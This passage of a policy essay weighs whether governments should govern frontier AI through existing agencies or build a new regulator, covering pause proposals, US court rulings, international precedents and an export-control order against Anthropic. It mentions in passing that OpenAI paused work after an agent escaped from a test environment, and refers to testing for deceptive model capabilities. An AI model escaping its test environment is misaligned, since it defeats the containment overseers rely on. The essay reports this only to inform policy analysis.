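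The result changes if later years are more dangerous in themselves. If each year's importance grows in proportion to its distance from now, so that the tenth year counts twice as much as the fifth, the strategies score 0.30, 0.65 and 0.67 on the same scale. Acting first is barely ahead, and it falls behind building alone if it adds more than about 1.6 years of delay, compared with 6.6 years before. Late risk is therefore a reason to worry about premise 4, particularly about lock-in, where a temporary arrangement becomes too hard to replace.

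The model also treats e, n and L as independent of one another, which is doubtful. An old agency that spends three years inspecting AI developers will train people a new agency could hire, which might shorten the lead time or improve the result. Those people might equally bring the old agency's bad habits with them. The model further assumes that governance can't change the length of the window, which many people who accept premise 2 would dispute.

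### Lengthening the window

If developers slowed down enough, there would be time to build a proper regulator first. Some now say they want to. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly, so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken. The company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

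On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that did not.

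Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, as the measure, but this would leave a large gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it for a limit, one of which is that it misses much of what makes models capable. Techkoll reports that Kaplan found large-scale reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, greatly improved Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss.

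In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the size of this gap using models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a strict cap would at most halve the speed of progress. A window that depended only on progress in AI might then last ten years on average instead of five.

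If a halt simply adds its own length to the window, a six-week halt would raise the model's score for only building a new institution by only about 2 percent. A four-year halt would raise it from 1.80 to 4.00, because the new institution would be certain to open in time. Even then, governments would do better to use existing institutions while they waited, which would raise the score to 4.75.

A halt of that length would be hard to arrange between companies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) analyses AI development as a game in which each developer does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone held back. If the payoffs have this form, warnings and good intentions are not enough to produce restraint. Repeated dealings can sustain it, but only if the developers are patient and someone detects and punishes cheating. OpenAI's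 experience fits this analysis. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". It now wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of Dasdan's claim, that voluntary pauses do not happen. But they are brief, and the companies chose when to start and stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving that choice with them. In September he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader in that position may be sincere and still prefer a slowdown that preserves the company's lead.

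States could instead impose the halt. The most detailed plans rely on controlling compute, the processing power that training requires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that combines hardware limits on chips, registries of who owns them, export controls, production quotas and licences. Someone has to write the rules, stop violations and audit the results. Officials would also have to keep lowering the threshold at which the rules apply, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. The paper cites as a precedent the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission revise compute thresholds without a full vote in Parliament.

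States hold nearly all of these powers, and existing bodies hold the ones that states could use soon. Trade ministries administer export controls, customs officers seize smuggled goods, and courts enforce fines. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume that the political will or the institutions are ready. A new agency could take over the work later, but the time needed to set one up is the problem that the pause is meant to solve. The firms would also have to cooperate by stopping training runs and opening their data centres to inspectors, and their boards would make those decisions under current corporate law.

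A pause that held would make premise 2 false, but it would depend on premise 3. Whether Congress could pass even a simple prohibition depends on why it has passed so little AI legislation. If its members don't understand AI well enough to write detailed rules, a prohibition would be easier for them to write. But if AI companies have enough influence to stop a modest reporting requirement, they will fight much harder against a law that shuts down their most valuable work.

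## What it takes to build a new AI regulator or international agency

Premise 2 is that reforming institutions or building new ones would take longer than the window, or use up much of it. Governments have built many regulators and a few international agencies, and the time those took is evidence about whether the premise is right. Britain opened an AI testing institute about six months after ministers announced the money for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, got its first general rules for inspections seven years after a president's speech proposing the agency. This gap is due more to how much legal power each body was to have and how many people had to consent than to the difficulty of the subject.

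### The case for a new body

Few people can test a frontier model properly, and most of them work for AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) predicts that such talent will be the scarcest resource for any new oversight body. If a government hired thirty-six of these people and spread them evenly across twelve agencies, each agency would have three, too few to test much. In a single agency, they could form separate teams to test for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception by the models.

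A single body would also make it clear whom to blame. If a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network, health, consumer protection and cyber defence officials can each plausibly claim that the model was somebody else's job. A new statute can also be written to cover the danger directly. An official whose powers concern unfair trade has no obvious grounds for acting against a model that is dangerous inside its developer's own data centre but hasn't been sold yet.

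A regulator that oversees only five companies is easier for them to capture than an agency that supervises many industries.

None of this shows that a new body could be ready in time, though Charlotte Stix (2021) suggested in *Foundations for the Future* that one might be. She argued that building an institution for the purpose could be quicker, cheaper and more effective than using time and political goodwill to restructure an old one. Reformers of an old agency must deal with staff who like their present work and outsiders who benefit from it, whereas a new agency has neither yet.

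Her comparison of building with reforming does not cover using an old body as it stands. There she leaned towards existing institutions, noting that governments often fall back on them in moments of unexpected change because that can be quicker than developing something new. She also warned that new institutions are hard to change, so a hasty design may constrain governance for a long time.

The European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019, and Stix thought one might well appear within ten years. In 2024, seven years after the Parliament's first request, the EU instead created the AI Office as a unit of the existing Commission.

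### Designs for an American regulator

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) sketches a possible full regulator. It would have five members, including a chair, because he thinks a group deliberates better than a single head. The commission could investigate AI companies and require regular disclosures from them. It could make binding rules and impose civil penalties, subject to court review. It might have to report on AI's risks within 90 days of its creation, perhaps with a classified version.

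Sunstein also wants the commission to have explicit power to issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. If it learned that a developer was about to publish the weights of a model that could shut down power stations, the weights would be out before an ordinary rule had gone through public comment. Agencies can already skip public comment if they have good cause, but a company could dispute that cause in court. A clear statutory power would leave less room for dispute. Sunstein is unsure whether the commission should license models or collect its budget from the companies, and he calls the whole list preliminary.

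Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would create an agency to license both the training and the deployment of frontier models, according to a summary of the bill reported by Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report to the agency, which would also regulate advanced chips. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches could face criminal penalties.

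Khanna's bill would also ban AI models that recursively improve themselves, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Companies would have to wait, which would give them a reason to want the agency open soon. Under Sunstein's plan, companies carry on while the government hires staff and writes rules, and the public bears the risk. But only existing prosecutors and courts could enforce Khanna's ban before the agency opened.

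Google prefers a body that is mostly outside government. In June, Kent Walker (2026), its president of global affairs, proposed that an independent organisation with industry backing and federal oversight should set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Existing laws, updated where necessary, would cover ordinary applications of AI. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more detailed version. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

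The model for this is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Such a body can pay market salaries and doesn't have to wait for Congress to approve a budget. But the Council on Foreign Relations compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 crisis. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board. The Council would go further and use only money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while the industry could pay for shared testing equipment.

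A new agency needs access to AI models as much as it needs funding. Companies currently decide, for each release, what outside testers may see. An agency that depended on their permission could be formally independent and still examine only the models that companies chose to show it.

### Nine months of deciding

The White House has considered several of these options but has not built any of them. In March 2026 it told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. By July it was considering a new regulator. Claims Journal (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, much as FINRA does.

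The administration considered a new regulator partly because AI companies had complained. In June, Anthropic had temporarily disabled two models because of export controls, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its models at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and a standing regulator could give them more certainty than improvised interventions. The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

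In October the White House announced an AI task force led by two serving officials, the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), so its report is due around the end of January. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) expects the task force's leaders to let the six companies in September's accord set up a self-regulatory organisation, with voluntary guidance from government. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

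Lead time is usually measured from the decision to build a regulator, and this administration has spent nine months without making that decision. Its changes of mind are defensible, since a badly designed regulator would be hard to replace. Still, estimates of when a new American regulator could start work should include the time it takes to decide to create it.

### How long national bodies have taken

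The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is probably the best American precedent, because it is a recent regulator with strong powers over rich companies that did not want it. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed something like it in a 2007 journal article. The financial crisis, which such an agency might have softened, came in 2008, before the government took up the proposal. The Obama administration adopted the idea in June 2009, Congress passed the statute in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later.

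Even after it opened, the bureau lacked some of its powers, including supervision of lenders other than banks, until it had a director. Enough senators to block a vote had announced that they would not confirm anyone unless Congress first weakened the agency. President Obama installed Richard Cordray without the Senate's consent in January 2012, and the Senate confirmed him only in July 2013. Although the bureau was designed to avoid the failings of older regulators, it still depended on the Senate to confirm its director. It also took over many of its duties from seven existing agencies, so it was not entirely new.

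The Department of Homeland Security was set up much faster. A commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had recommended a homeland security agency early in 2001, to little effect. After the attacks of 11 September, President Bush proposed a department in June 2002, and Congress created it in November. Most of its 22 component agencies joined on 1 March 2003, nine months after Bush's proposal, forming a department of well over 150,000 people.

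The Department of Homeland Security performed poorly in its early years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, put the department's transformation on its high-risk list in 2003. In 2007 it judged that the department had met fewer than half of 171 performance expectations. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had lost its independence in the merger that created the department, responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and Congress reorganised it again the next year. The merger was one cause, along with weak leadership at the agency and the department's focus on terrorism. Reorganising takes up time that managers would otherwise spend preparing for the next emergency.

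A merger of that size is a poor guide to an AI commission with a few hundred staff. British departments are closer in scale, and the Institute for Government, a London think tank, has estimated that a new one costs about £15 million in its first year, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while staff settle in. Governments can easily afford that for AI, but it is harder to make up for the months officials spend arguing over pay scales and computer systems.

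| Body | Government's proposal | Opened | Main powers in use | Months from proposal to powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | June 2002 | March 2003 | March 2003 | 9 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | June 2009 | July 2011 | January 2012 | 31 |
| EU AI Office | April 2021 | Early 2024 | August 2026 | 64 |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | No legal powers | None |

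The European figure counts from the proposal for the AI Act, which did not yet provide for the Office, so it overstates the time the Office itself needed. But it fairly measures how long Europe took to get from a draft law to a body that could fine the developer of a general-purpose model.

### A new team in an old ministry

Britain's institute shows that a government can start testing AI models without passing a statute. Ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run it in June. In November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). It published its first test results in May 2024, thirteen months after the funding announcement.

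It could move so quickly because it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which already had a budget, lawyers, a payroll and a minister who answered to Parliament. No legislature had to agree on its design. It hired researchers from AI companies and universities, and could pay some of them well above ordinary civil-service rates. It had a mandate and acquired capacity within months.

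The institute has almost no authority. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, delay a release or correct a fault, and it cannot fine anyone. Developers let it test their models because they choose to. That may be enough while they want its help and good opinion, but voluntary testing is weakest in the most important case, when a company has reason to fear what the testers will find. Legal powers might also make companies less cooperative at first, if the institute's results could lead to a penalty.

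A draft bill in the United States, known as GAAIA, would add powers to a similar team, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center is now part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the research institute LawAI, the bill would move the Center out of that agency, authorise $100 million a year for it, and put it in charge of rules on transparency and independent audits. Congress would be building a regulator around people who already know how to test models, which would shorten the slowest part of the work after enactment but would not make Congress vote any sooner.

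### Why Congress probably cannot make an AI commission independent

Independence from the president was one of the main advantages a new commission could offer over an ordinary department, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court made that independence much harder to obtain.

The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The statute let a president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) recounts that President Trump gave a different reason when he dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025, saying that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. She sued and won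 in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled *Humphrey's*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution vests the executive power in one president, that officials who exercise it do so on his behalf, and that he must therefore be able to remove them at will. The 1935 court had avoided this result by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". The majority replied that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that all of this is executive. The dissenters thought the history was far less clear. They argued that Congress had been creating partly independent agencies since 1887, and that six justices should not permanently settle such an old dispute.

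On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. In *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four against letting him remove her while her lawsuit continued. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority placed the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept free of presidential control because it feared political manipulation of money. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that Justice Kavanaugh added that any change to the Federal Reserve's protection would have to come through legislation.

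An AI commission has no precedent from the 1790s. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it executes "a congressional mandate against private parties". Sunstein's commission would do that whenever it fined a developer, ordered a disclosure or stopped a release. He therefore thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could protect its members from dismissal. He proposes instead that the president publicly promise to dismiss them only for cause. He admits that nobody could enforce this promise, and the next president would be free to ignore it.

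Congress can still use procedural rules to limit a president's control, and the Congressional Research Service mentions quorums and supermajority votes as options. If a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, requiring four votes for every enforcement action would let the minority block a politically motivated case. But a president who can dismiss commissioners at will could remove both minority members and leave their seats empty, and the commission could then take no enforcement action at all. This would prevent the president from using the commission against an enemy, but it would also allow the president to shield a friendly AI company from enforcement.

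Another option is to give the body less power. According to Gibson Dunn, the Court accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. Although no court has decided the question, the members of a panel that only tested models and published the results might therefore be protected from dismissal by the president. If they are, Congress must choose between an independent AI body that cannot give orders and a powerful one whose members the president can dismiss.

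A private body like the one Google proposed would avoid part of the problem, since the president would not appoint its board. But he appoints the officials who would supervise it, and after *Slaughter* he can probably dismiss them too. Courts are also wary of private bodies with public powers. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, so a similar body for AI might also need a government official's approval before imposing its heaviest penalty.

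The Court's result can be defended even for AI. Voters can punish a president for a disaster but cannot vote out a commissioner serving a fixed term. A president who controls the commission can also order it to act in an emergency without persuading its five members. But AI companies spend heavily on politics and employ people whom presidents listen to, so a commissioner who could be fired for investigating them has a strong reason not to.

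Older agencies lost their protection in the same ruling, so it narrows the difference between the FTC and a new commission without making the FTC the better choice. In the timing model, the ruling lowers n, the quality of the new institution, and so weakens the case for waiting. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch also urged courts to look harder at whether Congress may give agencies such broad powers at all. A new commission with a general power to make AI safety rules would be an obvious target for that argument.

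### International agencies

An international agency needs the consent of the states it will restrain. In June 1946, less than a year after the first atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would control fissionable raw materials and be the only body allowed to do dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. A United Nations commission endorsed the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted because of Soviet opposition, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

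*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and lists several explanations scholars have offered for the failure, including the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One group of researchers concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, since the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections before it had a bomb. They think any AI agreement that preserved one country's lead would face the same objection. Chinese officials could easily see a cap on AI progress that way if it took effect while American companies were ahead.

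The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, opened for signature in 1968, did better. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. Hatz also draws a more encouraging lesson from the 1940s, that a frightening technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable. A government with a well-prepared plan might get much further in the months after an AI disaster than in the years before it.

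In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and keep watch over the materials involved. States agreed on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency came into being in July 1957. Its first general rules for safeguards, the inspections and accounts meant to catch any diversion to weapons, followed in 1961 and covered only small reactors. The model agreement for inspecting all of a country's declared nuclear material dates from the early 1970s. Even these wider safeguards missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which inspectors discovered after the Gulf War of 1991.

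The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the standard example of a fast international agreement. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that major changes in global institutions require a crisis, as the League of Nations and the United Nations required world wars, but he cites the protocol as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. Scientists first warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In March 1985, states signed a convention with no binding limits. Two months later, British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Negotiations on a protocol opened in December 1986 and ended in September 1987, and the resulting limits took effect in 1989.

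The Montreal Protocol came into force nearly four years after the Vienna Convention was adopted, whereas the IAEA's statute was agreed about three years after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. The protocol then restricted production almost at once, without waiting for a new inspectorate. National governments enforced the limits through their own laws and customs officers, and the small secretariat belonged to an existing United Nations programme. States could also vote to tighten limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty each time. This would suit AI, where thresholds go out of date within months.

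AI resembles the ozone problem in one helpful way, which is that a small number of companies make the dangerous product. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, and American producers had reason to want their foreign competitors to face the restrictions they already faced at home. An AI developer that gave up its most advanced model would have nothing comparable to sell. Chesterman adds that AI develops quickly and that states don't agree on what the problem is or on acting together.

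Recent diplomacy supports his view. When states discussed AI at the United Nations' Summit of the Future in 2024, he writes, there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious institutions. The United Nations found that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while at least a hundred countries belonged to none. The General Assembly did not settle the terms of a scientific panel and a regular dialogue until August 2025, and neither can bind anyone.

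On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Eisenhower's proposal took almost three years to become an agreed text, and the WHO Pandemic Agreement took longer, even though it followed a disaster that affected every country. A year is probably enough for a statement of principles, but independent oversight would require states to decide who may inspect what, and the United States and China have shown little sign of accepting inspectors in their companies' data centres.

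A smaller group can move sooner. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could still be valuable, because a flaw that one developer finds may exist in another's model, but they will not restrain a developer that wants to carry on.

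### The price of speed

Premise 2 is false for bodies that test and advise. A minister with money and an existing department can have one working in well under a year, which is fast enough for any window for action worth planning for. But a body set up this way lacks authority, as the British institute does.

The premise is much stronger for a regulator with compulsory powers. If Congress passed a statute for Sunstein's commission in July 2027 and the commission followed the course of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it would open in July 2028 and the Senate would confirm its leadership in July 2030. President Trump would have to sign the statute, unless Congress overrode his veto, and he would choose any commissioners in place on opening day. By July 2030, most of a five-year window would have passed, though it could still be open.

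Legislatures can act faster after a shock, as governments did in both world wars and as Congress did in 2002 when it created the Department of Homeland Security, though that speed led to confusion in the department's early years. Relying on a shock is also risky with AI, because the first great disaster might be irreversible, whereas the attacks of 2001 and the ozone hole left time for a response.

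International agencies with real powers take even longer to build than national regulators, unless the leading states already want the same thing. A coalition can save time by leaving out reluctant states, but for AI these include the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Until those two countries agree, an international body can collect evidence and pass on warnings, but any orders to developers will have to come from national officials.

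Governments control much of the lead time. A legislature that wants a commission in 2030 can fund a testing team now, give it a legal right of access to models next, and add rules and penalties once the staff know what to ask for. Each step would be useful even if the next one failed. But companies comfortable with a weak body will resist a stronger one, and legislators may decide that the weak one is enough.

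## Using old statutes and existing agencies

An agency that already has compulsory powers can avoid most of the time it takes to set up a new regulator, provided the words of a law Congress wrote for something else cover the AI conduct at issue. The agency can issue a rule, which binds a whole industry but may take years, or an order, which binds one company and can take effect at once. It can also issue guidance to tell companies how it reads the law, but guidance binds nobody. If a company sues over a rule or an order, the agency must persuade a court that the statute gave it the power it used.

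In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A 1991 statute restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. Less than three weeks after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a voice generated by AI is "artificial", so the statute's limits applied to it. The statute would not have applied if the culprit had posted the same recording as an online video.

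### The case for existing mandates

Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels made the general case for this approach in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, during the 2024 election season. They wanted agencies to start with their existing powers because a divided Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive law soon. They also argued that it is easier to teach regulators who specialize in aviation or banking how AI works than to teach AI specialists about every industry that might use it. Many statutes are already broad enough to cover AI. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and propellers, whether or not the aircraft contains AI.

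This argument is persuasive for AI inside a product that an agency already regulates. An FAA engineer who knows how pilots react to false alarms will have a good idea of what to ask about an AI co-pilot. The argument is less persuasive for a general-purpose model that has not been released and is not yet part of any product. Corrigan and Daniels accept that some uses of AI will fall outside existing powers, and that agencies will need new testing methods and more technical staff.

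The main American powers all have gaps of this kind.

| Body | Older power | What it can cover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | False claims about a model, harmful consumer products | Dangers of a model that nobody has sold yet |
| Food and Drug Administration | Approval of medical devices | Software sold to diagnose disease | Most medical advice from general chatbots |
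| Federal Aviation Administration | Safety standards for aircraft | AI in cockpits and air traffic control | Everything outside aviation |
| Federal Communications Commission | Limits on artificial voices in phone calls | Cloned voices in robocalls | The same voices online |
| Commerce Department | Export licences | Advanced chips, probably model weights | Misuse by Americans at home |
| Treasury Department | Economic sanctions | Some cloud services for sanctioned countries | "Informational materials", which Congress exempted |

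The FTC has the broadest of these powers. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used a facial recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using such systems. The FTC did not need an AI statute to do this. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, the president can fire its commissioners without cause, so its choice of targets may depend more on politics.

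Powers that a president applies to AI by executive order are also easy to abandon. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office.

### Borrowed institutions in twenty jurisdictions

Governments outside the United States also rely on older bodies. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) measured this reliance in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official texts for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each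 provision, they recorded who bears the duty and whether it is legally binding. When a completed search found no provision, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

Of the 382 provisions found, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. The texts name 144 governing bodies, and 113 of them, nearly four in five, existed before they took on a role in AI. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those have no enforcement powers.

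Binding duties to test models are rarer still. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are in binding law, and 90 allow organisations to assess themselves. Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in their detailed findings they also count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act as such a duty. Even with South Korea included, only two of the twenty jurisdictions make developers test their models.

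Governments may turn to older bodies because these are more likely to have enforcement powers. About 65 of the 113 older bodies have them, compared with four of the 31 that governments created for AI, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. Older bodies also deal regularly with the companies they supervise. The United Arab Emirates central bank's guidance on AI creates no statutory duty, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

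A regime borrowed to govern AI still responds only to the events lawmakers designed it for. If a chatbot gives someone detailed help with making a toxin, there may be no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment, and so no duty to report it under the rules for those events. Agencies can sometimes fill such gaps themselves, as Israel's anti-money-laundering authority did when it told banks to report suspicions arising from deepfakes. But borrowed powers seldom extend to developers. Schwab and colleagues found 97 provisions in rules for single sectors, such as finance or health. Only four provide for examining the general-purpose model itself, and none of those is enforceable.

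The mapping covers law on paper, so it doesn't show whether anyone files the reports, reads them or has the staff to act on them. It excludes defence and national security, where governments may have done more about the worst dangers. That many governments use old bodies is also weak evidence that these bodies are the right ones. A government may choose its central bank because the bank is good at the job, or because no other body can punish anyone.

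These jurisdictions are also at a disadvantage compared with the United States because they must govern models that companies build elsewhere. American officials can give orders directly to most frontier developers, and did so in June 2026.

### The export-control letter

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to find and fix software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

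In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to two of its models without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone within hours.

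Lutnick eased the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security weaknesses, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

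Lutnick used a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls exports through published rules and lists, but it can also write privately to one company to say that a particular export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect immediately, with no public draft or comment period. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

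The legal grounds were narrower than the order. One was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other was a section of the Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But that worry does not explain why civilians in Canada also needed a licence.

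### Whether using a model is an export

People who use Fable send prompts to a server and get answers back, but they never receive a copy of the model's weights. Lutnick's order therefore depended on treating use of a model as an export.

The export rules cover sending an item abroad and also "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled chip designs to a French colleague at the next desk, the law treats it as an export to France. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is such a release. The Bureau explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, since it may not reveal the underlying technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient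 expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

The Bureau's own opinions support the same conclusion. In three issued between 2009 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote access. The bill is not conclusive evidence of this, because legislatures sometimes pass laws merely to remove doubt.

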